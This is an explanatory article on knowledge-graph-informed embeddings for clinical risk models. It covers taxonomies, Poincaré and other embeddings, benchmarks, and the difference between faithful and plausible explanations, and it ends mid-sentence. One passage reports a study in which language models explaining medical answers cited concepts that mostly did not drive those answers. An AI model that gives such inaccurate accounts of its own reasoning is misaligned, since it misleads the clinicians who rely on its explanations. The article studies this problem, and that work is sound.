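# Knowledge-graph-informed representations and the interpretability of deep clinical prediction models

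## What is a clinical concept embedding, and what would it mean for a model that uses one to be interpretable?

A clinical prediction model uses a person's health record to estimate how likely they are to develop an illness, return to hospital or die within a stated period. Much of a health record consists of codes, one for each diagnosis, drug or procedure. A deep learning model (a neural network with many layers) computes with numbers, so it represents each code as a list of numbers, or vector, called a concept embedding. Researchers may derive these numbers from patient data alone, or they may also use a knowledge graph, which records relationships between medical concepts, such as that viral pneumonia is a kind of pneumonia. An embedding that uses a knowledge graph is called a knowledge-graph-informed representation. Researchers who build one usually hope for better predictions, and often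 for a more interpretable model as well. Better prediction is fairly easy to measure, but interpretability is harder because the word has several meanings.

### From a health record to a predicted risk

In *Patient-Level Prediction*, a textbook chapter on prediction from health databases, Rijnbeek and Reps give the problem a standard form, which is to predict who in a target cohort will have a given outcome within a given time. The target cohort might be everyone with a new diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a disorder of heart rhythm, and the outcome might be a stroke. Each person has an index date, the day they enter the cohort and the prediction is made. The observation window is the part of their record leading up to that day, and the model may not use anything later. The time-at-risk is the period after the index date in which the outcome may occur.

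The model's input depends on when a code was recorded, as well as whether it was recorded. In an example from the chapter, two patients both have a code for high blood pressure. One patient's code dates from four months after the index date, so the model's input for high blood pressure is 0. The other's dates from a month before, so the input is 1. A 0 is also ambiguous because the patient may not have had the condition or a doctor may not have recorded it, and the model cannot distinguish the two cases.

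Studies choose these periods differently. John, Kors and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical semantics for lung cancer prediction*, used 365 days of records to predict lung cancer over the next 1,095 days. *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models* used five years of records to predict dementia in the following year. For patients with dementia, it set the index date exactly one year before the diagnosis, a day that no clinic could identify in advance. *A transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality* avoided this problem by choosing each heart failure patient's index date at random from the days when the patient was alive and under follow-up.

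The model outputs a predicted risk between 0 and 1. A common measure of its quality is the AUROC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random person who had the outcome than to a random person who did not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Most published clinical models score between 0.6 and 0.8, according to Rijnbeek and Reps.

### One-hot coding

An invented patient is a woman of 58 whose index date is a visit to her doctor. Her record for the year before that visit shows bacterial pneumonia, a wrist fracture and a prescription for an inhaler. The simplest way to turn these entries into numbers is one-hot coding. The designer lists all N codes in a fixed order, and each code becomes a vector of N places with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else. With only three diagnoses in the list, bacterial pneumonia is (1, 0, 0), viral pneumonia is (0,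 1, 0) and wrist fracture is (0, 0, 1). Adding the vectors for the woman's two diagnoses gives (1, 0, 1).

The straight-line distance between any two different one-hot vectors is √(1² + 1²) = √2, or about 1.41, so the two pneumonias are as far from each other as either is from the fracture. *KEEP* (2025), which proposes a way to combine medical terminologies with patient data, criticizes one-hot vectors for making all diagnoses equally different, and for being extremely long and almost entirely zeros.

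The disadvantage of giving each code its own place in the vector mainly affects rare codes. A logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, has a separate weight for each code, so a thousand patients with viral pneumonia contribute nothing directly to the weight for bacterial pneumonia. But because each weight belongs to one named code, a reader can look it up. An embedding loses some of that simplicity but can represent how similar codes are to each other.

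### Taxonomies and knowledge graphs

Medicine already has several systems that record which conditions are alike. One is SNOMED CT, a clinical terminology used in more than eighty countries. It contains concepts and the relations between them, and its "is a" relations form a hierarchy. In an example from SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Basics*, bacterial pneumonia and viral pneumonia each have an "is a" link to pneumonia, which has one to infectious disease of lung. Pneumonia is the parent of the two specific forms, and infectious disease of lung is an ancestor of both. This kind of hierarchy is a clinical taxonomy.

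A concept may have more than one parent, so the hierarchy is not a simple tree. For example, SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT as a Health Terminology* shows haemorrhage of the digestive system as both a kind of bleeding and a kind of digestive disorder.

SNOMED CT also has other kinds of relations. For example, viral pneumonia has a "causative agent" link to virus and a "finding site" link to lung tissue. A knowledge graph is a network of concepts with stated relations between them, and a taxonomy is the special case with only one kind of relation. The "is a" links alone give a model no information about causes.

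Health services use the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) for statistics on death and disease, for payment and for research, as WHO's *International Statistical Classification of Diseases and Related Health Problems (ICD)* describes. OxfordIHTM's *The ICD-11 Foundation and Linearization* explains that each entry in the tabular lists of the current version, ICD-11, has a single parent so that no case is counted twice, although the larger collection behind the lists allows several. The lists therefore have to file a digestive haemorrhage, for example, in one place.

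The Clinical Classifications Software (CCS), maintained by the US agency AHRQ, is coarser still, sorting ICD codes into broad groups for analysis. *Clinical Classifications Software Refined (CCSR) for ICD-10-CM Diagnoses* groups more than 70,000 codes into just over 530 categories across 22 body systems. It can assign a code to several categories, whereas the original CCS allowed only one. There is no single official measure of how similar two diagnoses are, so an embedding that agrees with medical knowledge agrees with a particular classification designed for a particular use.

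### From codes to vectors, and from vectors to a risk

An embedding replaces the long one-hot vector with a short one, often of ten to a few hundred numbers. These short vectors form the columns of a d × N matrix **Z**, where d is the length of each vector and N is the number of codes. *Text-Attributed Knowledge Graph Enrichment with Large Language Models for Medical Concept Representation* (2026) defines the vector for a visit as **v** = **Zu**, where **u** is a vector of 0s and 1s that marks which codes the visit contains. Multiplying by **u** adds up the columns of **Z** for those codes.

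As an invented example, suppose d is 2, and let bacterial pneumonia be (0.9, 0.1), viral pneumonia (0.8, 0.2) and wrist fracture (−0.7, 0.6). The two pneumonias are 0.14 apart, and bacterial pneumonia is 1.68 from the fracture. The vectors for the woman's two diagnoses, bacterial pneumonia and wrist fracture, add up to (0.2, 0.7). Neither coordinate has a name or a unit, so a reader can learn little from the number 0.2, though they can learn something from which vectors are close together.

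The values in **Z** commonly come from one of three sources: random starting values that change as the whole model trains on its prediction task, an earlier round of training on patient records, or a knowledge graph. *xMICD* (2026) distinguishes similarity based on two codes' positions in a taxonomy from similarity between learned vectors, which may reflect how often conditions occur together. High blood pressure and high cholesterol are different kinds of disorder that often affect the same people, so the two measures can differ for this pair without either being wrong.

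Interest in using knowledge graphs has grown. *Knowledge Representation and Management* (Charlet and Cui, 2025) describes how a medical informatics yearbook chose its three best papers from 1,666 published in 2023. Two of the three used knowledge graph embeddings, one to predict readmission to intensive care and the other to measure distances between diseases.

The embeddings then pass to the downstream network, the layers that turn them into a risk. Three types recur in this field.

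A residual network, or ResNet, passes a vector through a series of layers, each of which computes a correction and adds it to its input. The network needs one fixed-length vector per patient, so John and colleagues averaged the vectors of each patient's codes, which discards the order of events.

A recurrent network preserves the order of visits by processing them one at a time and updating a running summary with each one. The final summary represents the patient's whole history.

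A transformer takes in all the items together. In each layer, it computes attention weights for each item that set how much of every other item's vector to mix into that item's own. After several layers, the vector that began as "bacterial pneumonia" also contains information about the inhaler and the fracture.

Some designs add context even earlier. *REFINE* (2026) treats a record as an ordered series of visits and computes each code's vector from both the code and the patient's history, so the same diagnosis can have different vectors in different patients.

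Whatever the model's type, its last layer usually produces a single score s, which the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts to a number between 0 and 1. If the woman's score were −3.2, her predicted risk would be about 0.04, or 4%. The model uses thousands or millions of learned weights to compute that risk from her three codes.

### Four things "interpretable" can mean

The weakest claim is that the model has *readable inputs*. A doctor can understand "bacterial pneumonia" in the woman's record, but not a single pixel of an X-ray on its own. The diagnosis code keeps its label when the model represents it as a vector, so almost any model that uses coded diagnoses meets this standard, even one with random embeddings.

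*Medical agreement* is a stricter requirement on the representation. Vectors for conditions that a taxonomy or experts consider related should lie closer together than vectors for unrelated ones. Researchers can check this without reference to any particular patient or prediction.

For a particular output to be an *explained prediction*, a person should be able to tell why this woman received 4% and not 1% or 20%, which entries in her record raised or lowered the figure, and whether some combination of them mattered.

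A *useful explanation* improves a decision. Gazzotti, Faron and colleagues (2022), in *Extending electronic medical records vector models with knowledge graphs*, illustrate what designers intend with a scenario in which a general practitioner looks at a 57-year-old patient's risk of hospitalisation. The software lists five factors that she could act on. When she selects smoking and depression, the displayed risk falls from 61% to 44%, and she and the patient then negotiate what he will try first.

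That scenario also shows how easy it is to confuse the meanings of "interpretable". The fall from 61% to 44% is a change in the model's output. Giving up smoking might not lower this man's real risk by the same amount, because the model learned from associations in records, which may not reflect cause and effect. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, similarly argue that when a model scores how much each input contributed, accurate ranking, physiological plausibility, faithful explanation, user comprehension and benefit to patients are different properties, and each needs its own evidence. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework from scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, hold that only studies with medical professionals can establish whether an explanation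 is useful, for instance by comparing how well they do a task with and without it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Researchers often conflate the two, but a convincing explanation can still misdescribe the model.

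A well-known case from pneumonia care shows that a readable rule can fit the data and still be unsafe to act on. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount a mid-1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate system, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, but using it to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients.

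The researchers were certain that the neural networks had also learned the pattern. They could have fixed that one fault, but they did not use the networks on patients because nobody could tell what other patterns like it the networks had learned.

Suppose such a network gives an asthmatic patient a low risk, largely because of the asthma. An explanation that lists asthma as protective is faithful but implausible, so a doctor would object to it and expose the fault. If the explanation instead credits the patient's normal temperature and blood pressure and leaves out asthma, it is plausible but unfaithful. The doctor has every reason to accept it and may send the patient home. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this may be the worst kind of explanation to rely on for a serious decision.

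Something similar happens in practice, at least with language models that explain their own answers. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six of these models 150 medical examination questions and asked which clinical concepts had mattered. The models cited the sort of concepts that a clinician would expect, but deleting a cited concept from the question changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. The test is rough, since a model may infer a deleted detail from the rest of the question, and these models differ a good deal from a risk model built on diagnosis codes.

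When doctors say whether an explanation makes sense, they are judging its plausibility, which does not establish whether it is faithful. An explanation that improves users' decisions may also be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, even though the highlights would be unrelated to how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, and they recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs.

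Medical agreement is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, because it is judged against what clinicians know about disease. An explained prediction has to be faithful to what the network computed. Knowledge-graph-informed representations are well suited to providing readable inputs and medical agreement, since every vector belongs to a named concept and its neighbours can match an expert-built taxonomy. John and colleagues hoped that such representations might yield "more interpretable predictions". Whether they do depends on whether success with readable inputs and medical agreement also brings explained predictions and useful explanations.

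## How is a clinical taxonomy turned into distances?

In a taxonomy, the distance between two concepts can be measured as the number of links on the shortest path between them. Bacterial pneumonia and viral pneumonia are two links apart, because the path goes up to pneumonia and down again. A neural network needs coordinates, so researchers represent the concepts as points whose distances roughly match those in the taxonomy. For their lung cancer models, John and colleagues used Poincaré embeddings, a method from Nickel and Kiela's *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations* (2017). Two other families of methods, based on random walks and on typed relations, can start from the same graph and produce distances with quite different meanings.

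### Distance in the Poincaré ball

A Poincaré embedding gives each concept a position inside a ball of radius 1. In d dimensions the ball is the set of points x with ‖x‖ < 1, where ‖x‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance from the centre, or origin. The coordinates are ordinary numbers, but the geometry, known as hyperbolic, measures length in an unusual way. Its metric, the rule for the length of a very short step at x, is

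g_x = (2 / (1 − ‖x‖²))² g^E

where g^E is the ordinary (Euclidean) metric. Metrics apply to squared lengths, so the length of the step itself grows by a factor of 2/(1 − ‖x‖²). That factor is 2 at the centre, 10.5 at a point 0.9 from the centre and 100.5 at 0.99. The boundary of the ball is infinitely far from every point inside it.

Adding up the short steps along the shortest route between two points u and v gives their distance:

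d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

where arcosh(z) = ln(z + √(z² − 1)).

For u = (0.9, 0) and v = (0, 0.9), ‖u − v‖² = 1.62, and 1 − ‖u‖² and 1 − ‖v‖² are both 0.19. The hyperbolic distance between u and v is arcosh(1 + 3.24/0.0361) = arcosh(90.75), or about 5.20. Each point is about 2.944 from the origin, so the route through the origin has length 5.89. In Euclidean distance, the direct route is 1.27 and the route through the origin is 1.80.

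Suppose that u and v are siblings in a tree and their parent is at the origin. Siblings have no link of their own, so the shortest path between them in the tree runs through the parent, and the ratio of the direct distance to the distance through the parent is exactly 1. In the example, this ratio is 5.20/5.89 = 0.88 in hyperbolic space and 0.71 in Euclidean space. If both points move out to 0.99 from the centre, the hyperbolic ratio rises to 9.89/10.59 = 0.93, while the Euclidean ratio stays at 0.71. The direct hyperbolic route is only about 0.69 shorter however far out these two points go, so the ratio approaches 1 as both routes lengthen. De Sa, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings*, point out that this happens even when the angle between the two points is very small, so a parent can have many children in slightly different directions.

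### Why trees need so much room

The number of concepts in a tree can grow exponentially with depth. If the root has three children and every other concept has two, the tenth level contains 3 × 2⁹ = 1,536 concepts. On a flat plane, a circle of radius 10 has a circumference of about 63, so placing the tenth level on it leaves about 0.04 for each concept. In the hyperbolic plane, a circle of radius r has a circumference of π(eʳ − e⁻ʳ). At radius 10 that is about 69,000, or 45 for each concept.

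Adding dimensions to a Euclidean embedding helps because each one provides new directions in which to place a concept's children. But *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings* (2018) explains that the volume of a Euclidean ball grows only polynomially with its radius, while the volume of a hyperbolic ball grows exponentially.

Some trees do not fit exactly into Euclidean space of any dimension. Suppose a parent has three children, each at distance 1 from it and therefore at distance 2 from one another. Two children can be 2 apart only if the parent lies midway between them. The third child would then have to lie directly opposite each of the other two, which would put those two in the same place. The Poincaré disk, the ball in two dimensions, can hold any finite tree with arbitrarily small error.

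### From a list of links to a set of points

The input is a list of linked pairs, such as (viral pneumonia, pneumonia) and (pneumonia, infectious disease of lung). John and colleagues paired each concept with its parents. In their main experiment, Nickel and Kiela also included more distant ancestors, which here would add the pair (viral pneumonia, infectious disease of lung).

Every concept starts at a random position very close to the origin, with coordinates between −0.001 and 0.001. For each linked pair (u, v), the program then draws some concepts that have no link to u, known as negative examples. Nickel and Kiela drew ten per pair. Training reduces the loss

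L = −Σ log( e^(−d(u,v)) / Σ e^(−d(u,v′)) )

The first sum runs over the linked pairs, and the sum in the denominator runs over v and the negative examples for u. Suppose u is viral pneumonia and v is pneumonia, at distance 1, and the negative examples are wrist fracture at distance 3 and migraine at distance 4. The fraction is 0.368/(0.368 + 0.050 + 0.018) = 0.84, and this pair adds −ln 0.84 = 0.17 to the loss. If pneumonia and wrist fracture changed places, the fraction would be 0.11 and the pair would add 2.17. Lowering the loss therefore brings linked concepts closer together relative to unlinked ones. Nickel and Kiela did not want to push separate branches arbitrarily far apart, because those branches might still be related.

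The minus sign at the front is essential, because minimising the formula without it would drive linked concepts apart. Nickel and Kiela omit the sign, as do John and colleagues, but both papers' results suggest that the error is only in the printed formula.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in many small steps. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which a concept's coordinates θ would have to move to raise the loss fastest, and the program moves them the opposite way. Near the boundary a small change in coordinates covers a large hyperbolic distance, so Riemannian gradient descent, the version for curved spaces, shortens the step there:

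θ ← proj(θ − η · ((1 − ‖θ‖²)² / 4) · ∇L)

Here η is the learning rate, which scales every step. The factor after it is 0.25 at the centre of the ball and 0.009 at a distance of 0.9 from the centre, so the same gradient moves the outer point about 28 times less. The function proj moves any point that has left the ball back to just inside its boundary. For the first ten passes through the data, called the burn-in, Nickel and Kiela cut the learning rate to a tenth of its usual value, which let the concepts settle into good directions before they moved outwards.

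The loss does not identify which member of a pair is the parent, because d(u, v) and d(v, u) are equal. General concepts tend to sit near the centre because they have to be close to many others, and specific ones move outward, where there is more room. Nickel and Kiela tested whether distance from the centre captured generality, using 2,163 pairs of nouns that people had rated for how strongly one is a type of the other. They multiplied the distance between two nouns by a penalty when the supposed parent lay further out than the child. The resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings, against 0.39 for Euclidean embeddings.

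Some newer methods build the hierarchy's order into training. Dilworth, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Retrieval with Out-Of-Vocabulary Queries*, embedded SNOMED CT by retraining a language model on concept names. They added a loss term that penalises a parent unless it is closer to the centre than its child by a set margin. *HCOE* (2026) also starts from a biomedical language model's vectors for clinical codes and pulls parents and children together in hyperbolic space.

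### Distortion and numerical precision

Distortion measures how much an embedding changes the distances in a graph. It is the difference between the embedded distance and the path length, divided by the path length and averaged over all pairs of concepts, so an embedding that preserves every distance has a distortion of 0.

A tree can be embedded with distortion close to 0 without any training. De Sa and colleagues describe a construction by Sarkar that places the root at the origin, spaces its children evenly on a circle around it, and repeats the process for each child. Lengthening every link reduces the distortion but pushes the points towards the boundary, where coordinates such as 0.999999 need many digits. A hyperbolic distance of d takes about d bits to store. In two dimensions, the construction needed almost 500 bits per number for WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in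 a hierarchy; using ten dimensions reduced this to 32. The number of bits grows in proportion to the length of the longest path in the tree but only with the logarithm of the largest number of children of any node, so short, wide hierarchies suit hyperbolic space better than long chains.

Ordinary hardware stores at most 64 bits per number. Mishne, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *The Numerical Stability of Hyperbolic Representation Learning*, calculated that with 64 bits the Poincaré ball can represent points up to a hyperbolic distance of about 38 from the centre. The computer rounds points farther out onto the boundary. Training tends to stall earlier, at about 19, because the update is then no larger than the rounding error. The Lorentz model, another coordinate system for the same geometry, represents points accurately only up to about 19 but is easier to train. With fewer bits, Lorentz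 distances fail closer to the centre, at a radius of 8.3 in 32-bit arithmetic and 2.8 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, according to *Rethinking the Fully Hyperbolic Vision Transformer in Polar Coordinates* (2026).

Training may also fail to find a nearly perfect embedding even when one exists. Van Spengler and Mettes (2025) report in *Low-distortion and GPU-compatible Tree Embeddings in Hyperbolic Space* that methods that learn positions by optimisation, including Poincaré embeddings, can be slow and unstable and can produce heavily distorted results. Constructions like Sarkar's guarantee limits on the error. Van Spengler and Mettes improved the spacing of the children and gained precision by representing each number as a sum of several ordinary ones, which works on the graphics processors (GPUs) that train neural networks.

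### Concepts with several parents

These guarantees are for trees, and SNOMED CT is not a tree. A tree has one fewer link than it has concepts, but the version of SNOMED CT that John and colleagues started from has 545,821 concepts and 760,951 links. Some concepts have more than one parent. Dilworth and colleagues note that diabetes mellitus is both a disorder of glucose metabolism and a disorder of the endocrine system. Both parents are kinds of disease, so the paths up from diabetes separate and meet again, forming a loop.

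Loops are a problem because no tree can reproduce their distances. Cutting one link in a loop of six turns it into a chain, and the two concepts on either side of the cut go from one link apart to five. *Neural Spacetimes for DAG Representation Learning* (2024) considers a node that can be reached through two parents and concludes that the resulting loop is "not appropriate for hyperbolic geometry". *Hyperbolic Disk Embeddings for Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2019) makes the narrower criticism that Poincaré embeddings do not suit graphs in which ancestors and descendants both grow exponentially in number.

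A Poincaré embedding can still accept such a graph. John and colleagues kept every parent, and training then places diabetes at a compromise position, reasonably close to both of its parents. How much this distorts the distances depends on the graph, so it needs measuring. *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings* instead gives each concept a cone that opens outwards from it, and training moves the concept's children into the cone. A concept with two parents can then lie where their cones overlap, without being especially near either parent.

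### Mean rank

The usual test of a Poincaré embedding is its mean rank. For the linked pair of viral pneumonia and pneumonia, the test ranks pneumonia by its distance from viral pneumonia against every concept that has no link to viral pneumonia. Pneumonia's rank is 1 if it is the nearest and 4 if three unlinked concepts are nearer. The mean rank is the average over all linked pairs, and the best possible value is 1.

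Nickel and Kiela embedded 82,115 WordNet nouns and reported a mean rank of 4.9 for Poincaré embeddings with five dimensions, against 1,157 for Euclidean embeddings with 200. The comparison was influential, but the Euclidean figure was wrong. Bansal and Benton (2021) reran the comparison with the original code in *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph*. With 50 dimensions, Euclidean embeddings had a mean rank of 1.8 and Poincaré embeddings 4.9. Bansal and Benton suspect that the original study had confined the Euclidean vectors to a ball of radius 1, which only the Poincaré method requires. When they imposed the same limit, the Euclidean mean rank rose to 1,276, close to the 1,281 originally published for 50 dimensions.

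Hyperbolic space kept a large advantage in low dimensions. With five dimensions, the rerun gave mean ranks of 6.8 for Poincaré embeddings and 3,646 for Euclidean ones. With 20 dimensions, the mean ranks were 5.2 and 244. Hyperbolic space is therefore useful mainly because it needs fewer dimensions. A clinical model that can use 50 or more numbers per concept may be able to represent a taxonomy's links equally well in Euclidean space.

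A good mean rank shows that linked concepts are generally closer to each other than to unlinked ones, but the distances themselves can still be wrong. De Sa and colleagues embedded a family tree of 344 mosses with a standard Euclidean method. The embedding scored a perfect 1.0 on mean average precision, which also depends only on the order of the distances, but its best distortion was 0.746, meaning the distances were off by about 75% on average.

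Even the order is only partly tested, because the score never compares a concept's distances to two concepts it is not linked to. For example, an embedding could place pneumonia at (0, 0), viral pneumonia at (−1, 0), bacterial pneumonia at (1, 0) and wrist fracture at (0, 1.2), using Euclidean distance for simplicity. Pneumonia is the nearest concept to both of its children, so both links have rank 1 and the score is perfect. But viral pneumonia is 1.56 from wrist fracture and 2 from bacterial pneumonia, so a list of its nearest neighbours would put the fracture ahead of the other pneumonia.

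An average can also hide failures or exaggerate them. If 99 links have rank 1 and one has rank 1,000, the mean rank is about 11, although no link has a rank near 11. When researchers compute the score on the training links, as in the WordNet figures above, it measures how well the embedding stored the graph, not how well it predicts links left out of training.

### Random-walk embeddings

Random-walk methods follow random paths along the links between concepts in a graph and record the concept names in order. They then learn vectors from these sequences, as older language software learned word vectors from sentences.

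In node2vec, a widely used version, two settings, p and q, control the walk. Suppose the walk has just gone from bacterial pneumonia to pneumonia. Going straight back has weight 1/p, going to a concept also linked to bacterial pneumonia has weight 1, and going anywhere else has weight 1/q. If pneumonia's only other neighbours are viral pneumonia and infectious disease of lung, neither of which is linked to bacterial pneumonia, then p = 2 and q = 0.5 give weights of 0.5, 2 and 2. Dividing by their total gives probabilities of 0.11, 0.44 and 0.44. A high q would keep the walk close to its starting point.

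The learning step raises the dot product of the vectors for concepts that appear within a few places of each other in a walk, and lowers it for randomly drawn pairs. The dot product is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. For a pair a and b with one random concept n, the loss is −ln σ(a·b) − ln σ(−a·n), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). In the invented vectors from the previous section, bacterial pneumonia is (0.9, 0.1), viral pneumonia is (0.8, 0.2) and wrist fracture is (−0.7, 0.6). The dot product of the two pneumonias is 0.74, and that of bacterial pneumonia and wrist fracture is −0.57. With wrist fracture as the random concept, the loss is 0.39 + 0.45 = 0.84, and training would reduce it further.

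Two concepts are near each other in such an embedding if they often appear on the same short walks or have similar surroundings in the graph. Siblings can therefore be very close even though no link joins them. The walk also doesn't distinguish between types of link. If a graph connects viral pneumonia to pneumonia by "is a" and to virus by "causative agent", both count as connections. Agarwal, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) applied both random walks and Poincaré embeddings to SNOMED CT in *Snomed2Vec*.

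### Embeddings of typed relations

A third family of methods gives relations their own vectors. These methods use triples of a head, a relation and a tail, such as (pneumonia, disease_to_symptom, fever), an example from *A Method to Learn Embedding of a Probabilistic Medical Knowledge Graph* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020).

TransE, one of the simplest of these methods, treats a relation as a fixed shift. If **h**, **r** and **t** are the vectors for head, relation and tail, the score is ‖**h** + **r** − **t**‖, and a true triple should score close to 0. Let pneumonia be (0.2, 0.5), the relation (0.6, −0.1) and fever (0.7, 0.4). Pneumonia plus the relation is (0.8, 0.4), which is 0.1 from fever. Training compares this score with that of a false triple, made by swapping in a wrong head or tail. If itching, at (0.1, 0.9), replaces fever, the false triple scores 0.86. The loss is γ + 0.1 − 0.86,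 or 0 if that is negative, where γ is the margin by which the false triple's score should exceed the true one's. With γ = 1 the loss is 0.24, so training would continue to separate the two scores.

Pneumonia and fever are 0.51 apart before any shift, and TransE is not trained to bring them closer, because a head has to be near its tail only after the shift for the right relation. "Is a" links are a particular problem because if bacterial pneumonia and viral pneumonia both have to reach pneumonia by the same shift, a perfect score would put them at the same point. Critics have raised the reverse problem, in which one head has several tails, but Li and colleagues did not find it significant in graphs with few kinds of relation.

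RotatE replaces the shift with a rotation. Each coordinate is a complex number, which can be drawn as a point on a plane, and a relation rotates each coordinate about the origin by an angle that can differ between coordinates. The score is ‖**h** ∘ **r** − **t**‖, where ∘ multiplies matching coordinates and every coordinate of **r** has length 1. Suppose there is only one coordinate, the head is at 1 on the horizontal axis, and the relation is a quarter turn that takes the head to i on the vertical axis. If the tail is at i, the triple has a perfect score of 0, although the head and tail are 1.41 apart. The opposite turn represents the inverse relation, and a half turn can represent a symmetric relation because two half turns bring a point back to where it started.

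### The SNOMED benchmark

In *Benchmark and Best Practices for Biomedical Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Chang, Balažević and colleagues (2020) compared several of these methods on a graph from SNOMED CT with 293,884 concepts, 170 types of relation and about 2.07 million triples. They trained TransE, RotatE, DistMult, ComplEx and SimplE. The last three score a triple by multiplying its vectors' coordinates instead of adding or rotating. For comparison, they used ready-made vectors from Snomed2Vec and from Cui2Vec, which learns from medical data such as clinical text instead of a graph. The source data list most relations in both directions, so they kept each triple and its reverse together in either the training or the test data. Otherwise, a model could have predicted a test triple correctly by reversing one from the training data.

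In the first test, the models filled in the missing concept in a triple. Chang and colleagues scored this with the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the correct concept's rank, because they considered mean rank too sensitive to outliers. A perfect MRR is 1. In the second test, a simple classifier sorted concepts into 32 semantic types using only their vectors. Two further tests counted how often a pair with a known causal relation had a higher cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors) than 95% of random pairs from the same categories. In the last test, a model was given two concepts and picked the relation between them.

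| Method | Missing concept, MRR | Semantic type, accuracy | "Causative agent of" pairs found by cosine | "Cause of" pairs found by cosine | Relation ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.346 | 82.7% | 76.5% | 97.8% | 72.7% |
| RotatE | 0.317 | 82.9% | 24.2% | 94.3% | 79.9% |
| ComplEx | 0.461 | 78.6% | 0.1% | 92.1% | 60.6% |
| DistMult | 0.420 | 79.4% | 1.4% | 97.1% | 56.9% |
| SimplE | 0.432 | 76.8% | 1.1% | 79.1% | 80.3% |
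| Snomed2Vec | – | 76.9% | 90.3% | 89.4% | – |
| Cui2Vec | – | 67.3% | 58.4% | 55.9% | – |

ComplEx was best at filling in missing concepts, but TransE and RotatE grouped the concepts more clearly by type. Most of the graph-based methods beat Cui2Vec by a wide margin on semantic type, which is not surprising, since SNOMED CT largely follows those types. The benchmark included neither Poincaré embeddings trained for the purpose nor any prediction about patients, so it doesn't show which method a clinical model should use.

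The two cosine columns are the most useful for interpreting distances. Both concern causes, yet ComplEx found 92.1% of the "cause of" pairs and only 0.1% of the "causative agent of" pairs. Chang and colleagues explain that "cause of" mostly links concepts in the same broad group, such as two disorders, which lie in the same region. "Causative agent of" links different groups, such as chemicals and disorders, which these methods place in separate regions. The vectors still contained the missing information. When RotatE could use its relation vectors, it ranked the correct relation first for 99.3% of the "causative agent of" pairs in the test data, although cosine similarity had found only 24.2% of such pairs.

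## What can be learned by inspecting distances between concepts?

Distance-based inspection means choosing a concept and looking at what lies near it in the embedding, usually with a list of nearest neighbours, an average similarity for a group of pairs, or a two-dimensional plot of all the vectors. A developer can do this before training the downstream network. It works well for finding faults in an embedding but much less well for showing what the embedding has learned about medicine, because two concepts can be close for several reasons and a developer can't tell which reason applies from the distance alone.

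### Finding faults

Some faults in an embedding are obvious from a list of a concept's nearest neighbours. For *Transfer Learning in Electronic Health Records through Clinical Concept Embedding* (2021), Ayala Solares, Zhu and colleagues trained five kinds of embedding on the records of 3.1 million UK patients, without a knowledge graph, and listed the ten nearest neighbours of high blood pressure in each. One method gave hypertensive heart disease, abnormal blood fats, angina and type 2 diabetes, as a doctor would expect. Another gave joint disease, back pain and chest infections, with cosine similarities above 0.93. These conditions have little in common with high blood pressure except that many people have them. They concluded that this method gives nearly the same vector to all the most common diagnoses, which makes it useless in practice.

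An embedding that places seemingly unrelated concepts close together can still support good predictions. In the embedding from BEHRT, a transformer, the nearest neighbours of high blood pressure were self-poisoning with sedatives and similar drugs, and Down syndrome. But when the researchers used each embedding as the starting point for a network that predicted high blood pressure, BEHRT's gave the best average precision, at 15.4% against 15.1% for the runner-up. It did worse on a second measure.

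An unexpected neighbour may also be correct. *ClinVec* (Johnson, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2025) embedded 153,166 codes from eight medical vocabularies. Most hormonal disorders formed one cluster, but a few lay among disorders of the eyes and ears. These were mainly eye complications of hormonal disease, such as diabetic retinopathy, so their position made sense. Two classes of antibiotic also lay close together, which seemed odd only because ATC, a drug classification, files one with gynaecological drugs and the other with skin treatments.

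When several vocabularies share one embedding space, distances can also help check the tables that hospitals use to convert codes between systems. If the nearest SNOMED CT neighbours of an ICD code all concern a different organ, the table's entry for that code is worth reviewing. The check can fail if the embedding's graph includes the conversion table, as ClinVec's does for ICD-9 and ICD-10, because a wrong entry then pulls the two codes together and makes them look like a good match.

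### Rare codes

Inspection can also show how far a rare code's vector depends on its relatives in the taxonomy. The method in *KEEP* has two stages. The first runs node2vec on the "is a" links between conditions. The second adjusts the resulting vectors to patient records using GloVe, a method that learns from how often two codes occur in the same patient's history. It minimises

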